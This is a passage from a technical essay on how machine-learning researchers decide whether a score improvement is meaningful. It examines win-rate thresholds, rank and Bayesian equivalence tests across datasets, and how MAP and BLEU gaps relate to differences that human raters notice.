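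With the 44 pairs that the sign-test formula requires, A needs 29 wins and gets them about 94% of the time if P(A>B) is 0.75. This restores nearly all of the planned power, but 44 is still below 58, so every significant result still meets the second condition.

Another option is to leave the runs unpaired and compare every run of A with every run of B, as the formula that gave 29 assumes. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) estimates the probability this way and counts a tie as half a win. The 2021 formula for paired runs counts a tie as no win, so if 10% of pairs tie, P(A>B) is 0.45 for two equally good algorithms. Ties are likely when the test set is small and only a few scores are possible.

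Medical researchers use more categories to describe where an interval lies. *Clinical significance in pediatric oncology randomized controlled treatment trials* (Howard, Goddard and colleagues, 2018) compared the results of childhood cancer trials with the smallest benefit that would change treatment. It graded importance as definite if the whole interval was above that minimum, probable if the estimate was above it but the lower bound was not, possible if only the upper bound was above it, and "definitely not" if the whole interval was below it. On this scale, 20 or 21 wins out of 29 pairs would be possibly important, 22 to 25 probably important, and 26 or more definitely important, whereas the 2021 test gives all these results the same label.

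Of 24 statistically significant results in the trials, Howard and colleagues graded two as definite, seven as probable and 13 as possible. In the other two, the new treatment was harmful. A rule based on the upper bound would have called 22 of the 24 meaningful, although only nine had an estimated benefit above the minimum. The minimum was partly an assumption, because Howard and colleagues took it from each trial's sample-size calculation, and only 4% of the trial questions they reviewed explicitly justified that figure as the smallest important benefit.

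A stricter test would put gamma in the null hypothesis. *Can testing clinical significance reduce false positive rates in randomized controlled trials?* proposes this for medicine, arguing that researchers who have already chosen a minimum difference to plan a trial should also use it to test the result. For two algorithms, H0 would be that P(A>B) is at most 0.75, and the lower bound would have to exceed 0.75 to reject it. The next table compares this criterion with the 2021 criterion and with an intermediate one that requires only the estimate to exceed 0.75.

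| True P(A>B) | Upper bound above 0.75 (20 wins in 29) | Estimate above 0.75 (22 wins) | Lower bound above 0.75 (26 wins) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 21% | 6% | under 1% |
| 0.65 | 41% | 15% | under 1% |
| 0.75 | 83% | 56% | 5% |
| 0.85 | 99% | 94% | 35% |

The threshold of 26 wins comes from the bootstrap. An exact binomial test at the same level would require 27. The strict criterion requires many runs. Even if A wins 85% of the time, 29 pairs will usually be too few to show that its win rate is above 0.75, and an 80% chance of showing it takes about 130 pairs. Bouthillier and colleagues wrote for researchers who can do only a small number of runs, and few of them could meet this standard.

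A statistical argument also supports the lenient rule. Vach and Gladstone (2013), in *A framework to assess the impact of applying formal criteria*, considered clinical trials planned with 90% power for a relevant effect. They found that the risk of having accepted an irrelevant effect after a successful trial was often rather small. Adding a relevance criterion lowered that risk but also led researchers to reject more treatments that had a relevant effect.

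Whether this reassurance applies to machine learning depends on how common small improvements are. Suppose that half of all new algorithms have a P(A>B) of 0.75 and the other half 0.60. With 29 pairs, about a fifth of the algorithms that pass the test will be from the weaker group. If three-quarters of new algorithms are in the weaker group, they make up 44% of those that pass. Passing the test is therefore weak evidence of a large effect in a field where most new algorithms are small refinements.

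Agarwal and colleagues repeat the upper-bound rule in an appendix, but in the body of their paper they advise against tests with a yes-or-no outcome and prefer to report an interval and the effect sizes compatible with it. Unlike "significant and meaningful", a report such as "A won 69% of pairs, interval 0.52 to 0.86" shows readers that 0.75 is neither established nor excluded.

For competitions with many entrants, Bouthillier and colleagues suggest raising gamma to correct for multiple comparisons. An improvement would then have to be larger to count as important merely because more teams had entered. The number of comparisons affects the risk of a false positive, so it is better to adjust alpha, which sets the width of the interval.

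### A gap measured in units of noise

P(A>B) depends on two quantities, the gap between the algorithms' average scores and the spread of the scores around those averages. Suppose that the scores of A and B are independent and both have standard deviation σ. The difference between one run of each has a standard deviation of √2σ, and A wins whenever that difference is above zero. Therefore

P(A>B) = Φ(gap / √2σ), and gap = √2σ × Φ⁻¹(P(A>B)),

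where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A P(A>B) of 0.75 corresponds to a gap of 0.95σ. Psychologists would consider this demanding, since by the convention that Perezgonzalez describes, a difference of 0.8 standard deviations is already large. It corresponds to a P(A>B) of only 0.71.

However, a lead of 0.95σ can be large or small in points of accuracy. If the standard deviation between runs is two points, A needs a lead of 1.9 points to reach a P(A>B) of 0.75. If it is 0.02 points, a lead of 0.019 points is enough, though hardly anyone would change software for it. The test can also miss a useful improvement. With a standard deviation of four points, a two-point lead gives a P(A>B) of 0.64, which is below gamma even if users would value the two points.

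P(A>B) also depends on the size of the test set. Suppose that A is half a percentage point more accurate than B, that both are right about 90% of the time, and that scores vary only because each run draws its own test questions. With 250 questions per run, P(A>B) is about 0.57. With 10,000, it is about 0.88. The algorithms and the effect size in raw points are the same in both cases, but the improvement counts as "meaningful" only with the larger test set. Pairing the runs on the same questions would cancel some of this noise, but P(A>B) would still depend on how much remained.

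*Which Leakage Types Matter?* (Roth, 2026) shows how far standardised and raw effects can diverge. Data leakage occurs when information from the test data influences training or the choice of model, which makes scores too high. Roth deliberately introduced leakage on 2,047 tabular datasets and measured its effect on AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. The standardised effect is the average inflation of AUC divided by the standard deviation of that inflation across datasets.

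Choosing among models by their test scores had a standardised effect of 0.93 and a raw effect of 0.040 AUC. Using test data to decide when to stop training had a larger standardised effect than picking the best of several algorithms (0.46 versus 0.27), but a smaller raw effect (0.008 AUC versus 0.013). Stopping on test data raised the score on 76% of datasets, so with a cutoff of 0.75, an inflation of only 0.008 AUC would count as meaningful.

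Roth's spread is between datasets, not between training runs, so the study illustrates the arithmetic but does not measure how often training noise leads to wrong conclusions. It also shows that the normal formula can be inaccurate. For a paired difference with a standardised effect of 0.93, the formula predicts a win rate of 82%, but scores were inflated in 92% of the datasets. Roth reports both scales and adds that the importance of a 0.04 difference depends on the decision. It could settle a Kaggle contest, while in clinical screening it could lead a hospital to deploy a model that does not meet the required standard.

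The scale deliberately omits raw units. A win rate is useful to someone who will train an algorithm once and use the result, because they may well want to know the chance that A will turn out better than B. But they will usually also want to know how much better. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that their version of the measure cannot distinguish an algorithm that improves every task by 1% from one that improves every task by 100%. They recommend reporting it alongside other summaries, such as the average score of the middle half of the runs.

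The test could account for the size of the gap if the researcher chose a margin m in raw points and counted only the pairs in which A leads by more than m. In the example with the half-point gap, a margin of half a point gives A a win rate of 0.5 with either 250 or 10,000 questions, so a larger test set no longer makes the improvement look more important. However, someone would still have to choose m, and a universal gamma was supposed to avoid that choice.

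### The stricter standard applied to averages

In the 2021 simulation, comparing averages of 50 runs missed about 90% of meaningful improvements, while counting wins missed 30%. However, the comparison of averages required a difference of at least 1.9952σ, which is equivalent to a P(A>B) of 0.92 when runs are independent.

If the true values of P(A>B) are spread evenly between 0.75 and 1, a judge who knows the true gap and accepts A only when that gap exceeds 1.9952σ will reject every algorithm below 0.92, or 68% of them. Under the paper's own conversion, which leaves out the √2, the cutoff is 0.977 and the judge rejects 91%, almost exactly the simulation's miss rate of 90%. So most of those misses, and perhaps nearly all of them, come from the higher standard and would remain if there were no noise.

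A fairer comparison holds each method to a similar standard. The table shows how often A is accepted with 50 independent runs of each algorithm, when σ is known and tuning is repeated for every run. The last two columns are for tests of whether A is better at all. The first test requires the averages to differ by 1.96 standard errors, or 0.39σ. The second, the 2021 test, requires 33 wins.

| True P(A>B) | True gap | Averages differ by 1.9952σ | Averages differ by 0.95σ | Averages differ significantly | 33 wins in 50 |
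|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 2.5% | 1.6% |
| 0.65 | 0.54σ | 0% | 2% | 78% | 51% |
| 0.75 | 0.95σ | 0% | 50% | over 99% | 94% |
| 0.85 | 1.47σ | under 1% | 99% | over 99% | over 99% |

Lowering the threshold for comparing averages to 0.95σ, the equivalent of gamma, removes most of that method's disadvantage. It still accepts only half of the algorithms exactly at gamma, because the average difference has to exceed the threshold, whereas the win-count test only requires that the data not rule out 0.75. But it accepts just 2% of algorithms whose true probability of winning is 0.65. An ordinary significance test on the averages detects more real differences than counting wins does, with a similar false-positive rate, because when scores are normally distributed, the size of each lead carries information that a win count discards.

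Bouthillier and colleagues also ran simulations with matched thresholds, converting each gamma into a gap with the formula Φ⁻¹(gamma) × σ. This is the right kind of comparison, but for independent runs the formula converts a gamma of 0.75 into a gap of 0.67σ, which corresponds to a P(A>B) of only 0.68. The threshold for comparing averages is then the easier one to meet. The formula is exact when paired scores have a correlation of 0.5, because the difference between them then has a standard deviation of σ.

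The original comparison is still evidence against any fixed threshold set well above the effects researchers hope to find. Counting wins also has practical advantages that cannot appear in a simulation with normal scores. It requires no estimate of σ, and one disastrous run can reduce A's count by at most one win. These are good reasons to use it on erratic algorithms.

### Thresholds taken from published gains

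The value 1.9952σ came directly from published improvements. Gamma is less closely tied to them, although Bouthillier and colleagues call 0.75 "representative of the published improvements" in an appendix. What counts as meaningful therefore depends partly on past publications, which are a biased guide.

Publishing only improvements biases the reported results even when nobody runs a significance test. Suppose researchers run a new algorithm and an old one once each, and publish only if the new one scores higher. If the two are equally good, the average published improvement is still 1.13σ, more than half of the average that Bouthillier and colleagues found. A gap of that size corresponds to a P(A>B) of 0.79, which is above gamma even though neither algorithm is better.

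Selecting results for statistical significance also exaggerates gains when the test set is small. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* gives an example with 500 test questions, a true gain of two points and models that agree on 90% of the questions. The standard error is about 1.4 points, so an observed gain must be at least about 2.8 points to be significant, and every significant gain is therefore an overestimate. In the paper's simulation, power was about 25% and significant results exaggerated the true gain by a factor of 1.9. With 2,000 questions, power was nearly 80% and the factor fell to 1.1.

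The exaggeration comes from selection, not from a fault in the individual measurements. The average observed gain across all possible experiments, including those that fail, would be close to two points. But if journals and leaderboards favour successful experiments, a researcher who averages the published gains will set the threshold too high.

Win rates are also overestimated, on average, when only results that pass the test of outperforming are counted. If A's true win rate is 0.65, it passes 41% of the time with 29 pairs, and its observed win rate in those experiments averages 0.73. If other researchers used the win rates of algorithms that had passed to revise gamma, those figures would be too high.

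*With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* provides direct evidence that weak tests were common in the literature of the time. It examined published claims of improvement on GLUE, a collection of language tasks that includes two of the 2021 paper's five. On SST-2, the film-review task, the average claimed gain was 0.57 points, while the smallest gain detectable with 80% power was 1.02. On MRPC, which tests whether two sentences are paraphrases, the figures were 0.63 and 1.62. The paper estimated that only 46% of the comparisons it surveyed had adequate power. Most of the source papers reported no significance test on the test set, so their criterion for claiming an improvement was more likely just a higher score.

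A threshold based on published gains can also fall as models approach the maximum score on a benchmark, because new methods can then add only fractions of a point. The threshold would fall whether or not users could notice the difference. On SST-2, the best model had reached about 97% by May 2020. The average claimed gain on that benchmark describes how much researchers had improved on earlier, weaker models, and does not show what another half point is worth.

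Bouthillier and colleagues still had reasons to use the published record. It is public, covers many tasks, and gives a threshold that no single author can adjust to suit a favoured algorithm. Exaggeration also distorts gamma less than the 1.9952σ, because 0.75 is well below the average published improvement and was chosen partly on the basis of simulations. The record helps with planning too, since it indicates how large an improvement a new method is likely to achieve and therefore how many runs a test will need. But in a Neyman-Pearson test, gamma is supposed to represent a worthwhile improvement, which is not the same as a likely one. Justifying 0.75 that way would require evidence of what users gain from an algorithm that wins three runs out of four, which the 2021 paper does not provide.

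## Classifiers compared over many datasets

Bouthillier and colleagues chose a win rate because a percentage point of accuracy matters more in some tasks than in others. Researchers had already met this problem when comparing classifiers, which are algorithms that sort examples into categories. They often run two classifiers on dozens of unrelated datasets and want one overall verdict. One solution was to rank the results and ignore how many percentage points separated them. A later one kept the percentage-point differences but treated any difference of less than one point as a tie.

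### Rank tests

Demšar (2006), in *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets*, surveyed 174 conference papers from 1999 to 2003 that compared at least two classifiers. Depending on the year, between 26% and 53% of them made some overall comparison, usually with t-tests or by counting wins. Demšar thought t-tests were unsafe here because score differences may not be comparable across datasets, a single extreme result can dominate the average, and most studies have too few datasets to check whether the differences are normally distributed. He recommended the Wilcoxon signed-rank test for two algorithms and the Friedman test for more than two.

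The Wilcoxon test sorts the differences by size, ignoring their signs, and gives the smallest a rank of 1. It then adds up the ranks of the datasets that each algorithm won. The null hypothesis is that the two algorithms perform equally well or, more exactly, that the differences come from a symmetric distribution with a median of zero.

Demšar's example compares two versions of C4.5, a program that learns decision trees, on 14 datasets. One version has a setting fixed at zero and the other tunes it. The ranks add up to 93 for the tuned version and 12 for the fixed one. With 14 datasets, the result is significant at the 5% level if the smaller sum is 21 or less, so this one is. Tuning raised AUC by 0.0155 on average, but the test does not use that figure, so it shows that tuning tends to help without showing by how much. If every difference in AUC had been a hundred times smaller, the rank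 sums would have been the same, and an average gain of 0.00016 would have been just as significant.

The Friedman test has the same limitation. It ranks all the algorithms on each dataset and checks whether their average ranks differ by more than chance would explain. If they do, a follow-up test compares pairs, using a critical difference of

q × √(k(k + 1) / 6N),

where k is the number of algorithms, N is the number of datasets and q is a constant that depends on k and alpha. For four versions of C4.5 on 14 datasets, the critical difference is 1.25 rank positions. The best and worst versions were 1.18 apart, so the follow-up test found no significant pair, although the Friedman test had rejected equality overall. With 1,400 datasets the critical difference would be 0.125. The formula contains no scores, so it cannot tell a researcher whether a gap in ranks is worth having.

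Demšar wrote that these tests give some reassurance that a result is not random, but should not determine whether a paper is published.

### The case against testing for equality

Eleven years later, in *Time for a Change* (Benavoli, Corani and colleagues, 2017), Demšar and three co-authors urged the field to abandon null-hypothesis tests. They compared five classifiers on 54 datasets. Most of their examples use two of these classifiers: naive Bayes, which assumes that features are independent within each category, and AODE, which relaxes that assumption.

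Their main objection is that two different classifiers will hardly ever have exactly the same accuracy, so a researcher knows before the experiment that the null hypothesis of equal accuracy is false. Rejecting it mainly shows that there was enough data. On the hepatitis dataset, the p-value for naive Bayes against AODE fell from 0.077 with 15 of the 100 available results to 0.048 with all of them, although the difference in accuracy was tiny.

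The objection is largely right, but needs qualifying. Exact ties may occur on particular datasets. The average difference between naive Bayes and AODE was 0.000 on two of the 54. A significant result also usually shows which classifier is ahead, which a researcher may not have known. The hepatitis example does not show that more results will always produce significance. Its 100 results come from repeatedly dividing the same dataset into training and test parts, and the significance test allows for the resulting overlap. Even unlimited repetition would have reduced the standard error by only another 4%. To make a trivial difference significant, a researcher needs larger datasets or more of them.

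Benavoli and colleagues also warn against the opposite mistake of reading a non-significant result as evidence of equality. When they compared naive Bayes with AODE on two other datasets, the p-values were almost the same, 0.622 on audiology and 0.598 on breast-cancer. But the differences on audiology lay almost entirely within one point of zero, while those on breast-cancer were more spread out. The evidence for a practical tie is therefore stronger on audiology, but the p-values do not show this.

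### From a posterior distribution to three probabilities

The proposed replacement starts from the same data. For each dataset, the researcher divides the examples into ten parts, trains both classifiers on nine of them and tests on the tenth, until each part has served once as the test set. Doing this with ten different divisions gives 100 differences in accuracy. Because the training sets overlap, these are not independent. If σ is their standard deviation, the method estimates the variance of their average as

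σ² × (1/100 + 1/9),

which is about 12 times what it would be for independent results.

The researcher then chooses a prior distribution for the true average difference and updates it with the data. The resulting posterior distribution gives the probability of every possible value of the difference. With the prior that Benavoli and colleagues use for a single dataset, the posterior is a bell-shaped curve (a Student distribution) centred on the observed average, with the standard error as its width.

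The paper then defines a region of practical equivalence, which for accuracy covers differences from −1 to +1 percentage points. The area under the curve inside this region is the probability that the two classifiers are practically equivalent. The areas on either side are the probabilities that one classifier or the other is better by more than one percentage point.

If one of the three probabilities exceeds 95%, the researcher can announce the corresponding verdict; otherwise there is no verdict. The 95% threshold follows from treating a wrong verdict as 20 times as bad as no verdict, since announcing one is then worthwhile only when the chance of error is below 1 in 20. If a wrong verdict were only 5 times as bad, the threshold would be 80%.

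Five classifiers make ten pairs, so the 54 datasets gave 540 comparisons.

| Significance test | Practical difference | Practical tie | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significant (199) | 142 | 6 | 51 |
| Not significant (341) | 0 | 74 | 267 |

In six cases the two methods seem to contradict each other, because the difference is significant but almost certainly smaller than a point. The ordinary test could not have identified the 74 practical ties. But the Bayesian method was inconclusive in 318 of the 540 comparisons (59%), including audiology and breast-cancer. Calculated from the reported averages and p-values, the probability of a practical tie is about 91% on audiology and 68% on breast-cancer.

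Benavoli and colleagues prefer a hierarchical model for comparing classifiers across all 54 datasets. It treats the true difference on each dataset as a draw from a common distribution, estimates that distribution, and uses it to predict the difference on a new dataset. One pair they compared was J48, a version of C4.5, and a variant that grafts extra branches onto the finished tree. The difference between the two was significant in a Wilcoxon test (p < 0.001). Under the hierarchical model, the probability that a practical tie is the most likely outcome on a new dataset was 100%, to the precision reported.

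The conclusion can depend on the statistical model as well as on the region of practical equivalence. With the region set at one point, a Bayesian version of the rank test, which uses only the average difference on each dataset, gave a probability of 0.91 that AODE was practically better than J48. The hierarchical model, which also uses the spread of the results within each dataset, gave a probability of 0.46 that AODE was practically better and 0.51 that the two were practically equivalent.

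### One verdict under several regions

The methods disagree on six combinations of dataset and classifier pair, including the comparison of AODE with naive Bayes on Hepatitis. AODE was 0.212 points more accurate on average, with a p-value of 0.048. With 99 degrees of freedom, that p-value corresponds to a difference of 2.00 standard errors, so the standard error is 0.106 points. The mean difference and standard error determine the posterior distribution, which gives the probability for any other region.

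| Region (points) | AODE better | Practical tie | Naive Bayes better | Verdict at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±1 | 0% | 100% | 0% | tie |
| ±0.5 | 0.4% | 99.6% | 0% | tie |
| ±0.3 | 20% | 80% | 0% | none |
| ±0.2 | 55% | 45% | 0% | none |
| ±0.1 | 85% | 14% | 0.2% | none |
| ±0.03 | 96% | 3% | 1% | AODE better |
| no region | 97.6% | – | 2.4% | AODE better |

The paper reports only the top row, in which a tie is practically certain. The verdict remains a tie for any region wider than about ±0.39 points. For regions narrower than about ±0.036 points, the verdict is that AODE is better, which agrees with the significance test, and for widths in between there is no verdict. A researcher who cares about differences of half a point would therefore reach the same conclusion as one who cares about a full point, but one who cares about a fifth of a point could not conclude anything. The one-point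 region is wide enough that its exact size hardly matters on this dataset, though it matters a great deal for other pairs.

### Where the one-point region comes from

Benavoli and colleagues barely justify their choice of one point. They call it sensible for classification and add in a footnote that other fields might need a different value.

Some evidence supports a similar number. Wainer (2016), in *Comparison of 14 different families of classification algorithms on 115 binary datasets*, split each dataset in half, trained on each half and tested on the other. For the three best algorithms on each dataset, the median difference between the two error rates was 1.12 percentage points. A second estimate, which compared the error predicted during tuning with the error on new data, gave 1.34 points. Wainer used the smaller figure as the threshold of irrelevance, reasoning that it is futile to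 pursue an improvement that a new sample of data could easily eliminate. As a check, Wainer looked at a Kaggle contest to tell cats from dogs, in which the accuracies of the top 50 entries on the public and private test sets differed by a median of 0.68 points.

The futility argument applies to someone with one small dataset who will use the classifier once. It is weaker for the developer of a widely used algorithm, because luck averages out across many users' datasets, while a steady gain of half a point remains. Chance also affects two algorithms in much the same way when they are tested on the same new sample, so the gap between them may change less than either score.

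The threshold also depends on the size of the datasets. For a classifier with 90% accuracy, the sampling of test examples alone would produce a median change of 1.12 points with about 650 examples in each half, and 0.11 points with 65,000. The change would be ten times smaller, even though a given difference in accuracy would not be ten times as important to users.

The choice of threshold affected Wainer's main finding, that the three best algorithms (random forests, gradient boosting and a type of support vector machine) are equivalent in practice. An ordinary rank test had found no significant difference among them. A Bayesian analysis with the 1.12-point threshold put the probability of equivalence at 0.83 for random forests and the support vector machine, and at 0.74 and 0.64 for the other two pairs. Halving the threshold lowered these probabilities to 0.51, 0.41 and 0.33. Even with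 the larger threshold, none reaches the 0.95 that Benavoli and colleagues require. A version of the model that tolerates outliers made equivalence almost certain for all three pairs, but Wainer preferred the more cautious version.

A later paper by Wainer, *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms*, points out that the 2017 paper never justified its one-point region. Wainer notes that the region is close to the 2016 threshold but twice as wide as one he and a co-author proposed in 2021. He also objects that a one-point difference is probably negligible at 79% accuracy but impressive at 98%.

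A one-point gain in accuracy removes a larger share of a classifier's errors when accuracy is already high. Improving from 60% to 61% reduces errors from 4,000 to 3,900 per 10,000 examples, or by 2.5%, while improving from 98% to 99% halves them, from 200 to 100. The one-point convention therefore treats classifiers with accuracies of 99.0% and 99.9% as tied, although the first makes ten times as many errors as the second.

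This does not prove that the region should always shrink as accuracy rises. Each of these one-point improvements avoids 100 errors per 10,000 examples. If every error costs the same, as a wrongly sorted parcel might, a one-point improvement saves the same amount at 60% accuracy as at 98%. The relative reduction in errors matters more when the error rate determines how people can use the system, for instance whether they still have to check every result. A single region for 54 unrelated datasets cannot fit both situations, and that region applies only to accuracy. According to the Bradley-Terry paper, nobody had proposed an accepted region for other common measures such as AUC.

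### A region scaled to each dataset

The same paper offers a "local" region, whose width varies by dataset. The researcher divides the difference between two algorithms' average scores by the typical standard deviation of their scores across the test parts, or folds. If the result, an effect size called Cohen's d, is 0.4 or less, the algorithms count as tied on that dataset.

On the cmc dataset, two gradient-boosting programs had accuracies of 52.5% and 52.4% over four folds. Counting wins would give the first program a full win. But the scores varied between folds with standard deviations of 1.8 and 2.9 points, which combine to about 2.4. The local region is therefore about one point on either side of zero, and the programs tie. If the combined standard deviation had been only 0.2 points, the region would have been ±0.08 points.

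This avoids choosing a single number of points for all datasets, and it works for any measure with a meaningful average on a single dataset, including errors in dollars. But like other thresholds measured in units of noise, it is not tied to the value of the improvement.

The paper justifies its threshold of 0.4 by calculating that detecting an effect of that size, with a 30% risk of each kind of error, would take about 30 measurements per algorithm. Researchers typically have between three and ten folds, so the paper discounts smaller effects as too hard to detect. With 100 folds, it allows the threshold to fall to 0.2. So the paper uses a minimum detectable effect as a minimum meaningful difference, and the threshold falls when the researcher collects more results, even though the algorithms and their users are the same.

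The local region was also meant to make the paper's predictions less overconfident, but it made little difference. When the model learned from 20 datasets and predicted win rates on ten new ones, its 90% intervals contained 39% of the observed rates without the local region and 44% with it. Some of the shortfall from 90% is unavoidable, because a win rate measured on ten datasets is very imprecise.

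### The same margin in a frequentist test

A follower of Neyman and Pearson can accept most of this criticism and still use a significance test by switching to an equivalence test, whose null hypothesis is that the difference is at least as large as a chosen margin. With a margin of one point on the hepatitis dataset, the observed difference of 0.212 points is 7.4 standard errors inside the margin, so the equivalence test also leads to the conclusion of a practical tie.

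As the margin narrows, the equivalence test at the 5% level stops declaring a tie at about ±0.39 points, as the Bayesian rule does. The two agree because the prior in the single-dataset analysis makes each tail of the posterior numerically equal to a one-sided p-value. They differ slightly when both tails matter, because the Bayesian rule adds the tails together while the equivalence test checks each one separately. The change of verdict on hepatitis therefore came entirely from the region.

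Benavoli and colleagues compared a Bayesian method that had a margin with a frequentist test that had none, so their counts do not show what the Bayesian part contributed. They attribute the smaller number of claimed differences to this margin. They also write that alpha would need to "set the required effect size" to be meaningful, which is close to what a Neyman-Pearson design requires of H1. Equivalence tests were also known in the field. Wainer described them in 2016 before choosing a Bayesian analysis, and the Bradley-Terry paper says they are uncommon in computing.

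A Bayesian analysis gives the probability of a tie, which is what most readers want to know. A hierarchical model can also combine results from many datasets while allowing for how precisely each was measured. But the researcher has to defend a prior and a model, and the conflicting results for AODE and J48 show that the choice of model can determine the conclusion.

The frequentist design makes it easier to see in advance whether an experiment can answer the question. The standard error on the audiology dataset was about 0.53 points. Even if naive Bayes and AODE were exactly equal on it, an equivalence test with a one-point margin would find a tie less than a fifth of the time. A researcher who calculated this first would know to look for a larger dataset, or to accept a wider margin if the application allowed one.

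## Search and machine translation: thresholds checked against people

The win rate of 0.75 and the one-point region both came from researchers' views of their own benchmarks. People read the output of search engines and translation systems, so researchers in those fields could check whether a gap in scores matches a difference readers notice. Both groups started with a rule of thumb. Search researchers then mostly studied how many test queries they needed, while translation researchers eventually compared their rule with millions of human ratings.

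### Noticeable and material differences in search

To compare two search engines, researchers run both on the same topics (descriptions of what a user wants to find) after people have judged which documents are relevant to each topic. A common score is mean average precision, or MAP, which runs from 0 to 1. For each topic, the researcher goes down the ranked results, calculates the share of results so far that are relevant each time a relevant document appears, and averages those shares. If a topic has two relevant documents and the engine ranks them first and third, the shares are 1 and 2/3, and the average is 0.83. MAP is the mean of these averages over all topics.

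*Design of information retrieval experiments* (Dinçer, 2013) quotes the computer scientist Karen Sparck Jones's rule that a difference in scores above 0.05 is "noticeable" and one above 0.10 is "material". The rule is usually cited to her research review *Automatic Indexing* (1974). Dinçer mentions no experiment or user survey behind either number, so the rule is best treated as an expert's judgement.

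With some measures, it is easy to judge whether a difference would matter to users. In *Summary Performance Comparisons TREC-2 Through TREC-8* (1999), Sparck Jones compared entrants to the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), an annual evaluation of search systems, by the share of their first 30 results that were relevant. She grouped the teams into blocks five percentage points wide and did not rank them within a block. A difference of five points means one and a half more relevant documents in 30, and ten points means three more, which a user might well notice.

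MAP is harder to interpret. Dinçer lists 29 systems from the sixth TREC with an average MAP of 0.138, so a gain of 0.05 would improve the average system by 36%. A relative gain of 5% would be only 0.007. Anyone who remembers the rule as "5% is noticeable" could therefore apply a threshold about one-seventh of the right size.

Later researchers asked how large a difference had to be before they could trust it. Voorhees and Buckley (2002), in *The Effect of Topic Set Size on Retrieval Experiment Error*, estimated how often a new set of topics would reverse the ranking of two systems. They measured this for sets of up to 25 topics and extrapolated to larger ones. With the customary 50 topics, they needed a MAP difference of 0.05 to 0.06 to be 95% confident that another set would rank the systems the same way. Dinçer cites a power analysis by Webber and colleagues, who found that 50 topics could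 reliably detect only true differences of 0.06 to 0.08. Dinçer estimated that an observed difference of 0.035 is enough on average, but that the number of topics required varies from 10 to 722 depending on the pair of systems.

Several of these figures are close to Sparck Jones's 0.05, but they do not confirm it because they are minimum detectable effects or significance thresholds, which depend on the number of topics. With 200 topics instead of 50, Dinçer's average would fall from 0.035 to about 0.018, but the smallest difference users can notice would not change.

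### A point of BLEU

BLEU, introduced in 2002, scores a machine translation from 0 to 100 by counting how many of its short word sequences also occur in a human translation of the same text. It penalises output that is too short. A good paraphrase can score badly because its words do not match.

Machine translation researchers have long treated a gain of one or two BLEU points as real progress. Marie, Fujita and Rubino (2021), in *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research*, examined how authors supported such claims in 769 papers published at the main computational linguistics conferences from 2010 to 2020. BLEU appeared in 98.8% of the papers, and 74.3% used no other metric and no human evaluation. The share that tested any difference for statistical significance peaked at 65% in 2011 and fell sharply after 2016. Most authors judged a gain by its size alone and called it small,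 large or significant. Marie and colleagues concluded that the field had not agreed on what those words meant, and that authors should test every difference for statistical significance, whatever its size.

One of their examples comes from the 2020 contest at WMT, the field's annual conference on machine translation. In Japanese-to-English translation, a system called NiuTrans had a statistically significant lead of 1.1 BLEU points over Tohoku-AIP-NTT, but human evaluators ranked the Tohoku system first. A significance test on BLEU can show that one system matches the reference wording more often, but not that it translates better.

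A one-point gain can also come from text processing. When Marie and colleagues split the words differently and standardised the punctuation in the Tohoku output and its reference, BLEU rose from 25.5 to 27.8, although the translation itself had not changed. In 2019 and 2020, nearly 40% of papers compared their results with scores copied from earlier work, often without establishing that both had been calculated the same way.

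Marie and colleagues also argued that the significance of a difference is independent of its size. To demonstrate this, they replaced one sentence of the Tohoku output with a single token repeated 10,000 times. BLEU dropped by 6.8 points, yet a bootstrap test found no significant difference. The replaced sentence is missing from about 37% of the bootstrap's draws, and in those draws the two outputs are identical, so the test could not show that one was better. That result seems right for two systems that differ on only one sentence, but we can infer little from it about an ordinary gain spread over the whole test set.

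### The first large comparison with human ratings

A group at Microsoft had the data to check the habit directly. Kocmi, Federmann and colleagues (2021), in *To Ship or Not to Ship*, collected 2.3 million ratings of sentences translated by 4,380 systems. Paid bilingual annotators saw the source sentence and a translation, and rated the translation from 0 to 100. A typical comparison used about 500 sentences, and a system's human score was its average rating. For each of 3,344 pairs of systems, the group checked whether the metric and the annotators favoured the same one:

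accuracy = pairs ranked the same way by metric and humans / all pairs.

BLEU agreed with the annotators on 74.6% of pairs. COMET, a neural network trained on human ratings, agreed on 83.4%. Some of the disagreements were over pairs that the annotators could hardly tell apart. On the 1,717 pairs with a statistically significant difference in human ratings, agreement rose to 88.2% for BLEU and 96.5% for COMET. BLEU still gave the higher score to the system that people rated lower in 203 of those pairs, and in half of these the gap was more than 1.3 points.

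Testing the metric scores for significance helped. Among pairs with a significant difference in BLEU, the metric agreed with the annotators 83.4% of the time, though it still disagreed in about one case in six. However, 27.4% of the pairs without a significant difference in BLEU did differ significantly in human ratings.

The median of 1.3 points is evidence against the habit, but it describes only the cases in which BLEU was wrong. A researcher whose new system gains 1.3 points needs to know how often BLEU is wrong about a gain of that size. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020), in *Tangled up in BLEU*, had already developed a way to set metric thresholds using human judgements, counting both the insignificant differences that a threshold accepts and the significant ones it rejects. Estimating the error rate at each size of gain required a larger collection of systems.

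### Matching score gaps to agreement

Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Metrics Maze*, used an extended version of the Microsoft data called ToShip23, with 6,530 pairs of systems, 94 languages and more than ten subject areas. For each metric, they sorted the pairs by the gap in score. Around each gap they took the 300 pairs with the closest values and calculated the share in which the metric and the annotators favoured the same system. Because the results were uneven, they fitted a smooth curve,

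f(x) = φ₁ / (1 + exp(−φ₂x)),

where x is the gap, φ₁ is the highest agreement the metric can reach and φ₂ controls how quickly it gets there. They then read off the gap needed for each level of agreement.

The table gives their thresholds for seven metrics. BLEURT and the COMET family are neural metrics whose names include the year of the model. CometKiwi needs no reference translation. chrF compares sequences of characters. The last column interpolates between the published thresholds.

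| Metric | 60% agreement | 70% | 80% | 90% | Agreement at a one-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.78 | 1.39 | 2.34 | never | 64% |
| COMET-20 | 0.65 | 1.29 | 2.10 | 3.45 | 66% |
| chrF | 0.54 | 1.00 | 1.63 | 3.05 | 70% |
| xCOMET | 0.37 | 0.76 | 1.24 | 1.99 | 75% |
| BLEURT-20 | 0.33 | 0.66 | 1.07 | 1.73 | 79% |
| COMET-22 | 0.18 | 0.35 | 0.56 | 0.94 | 91% |
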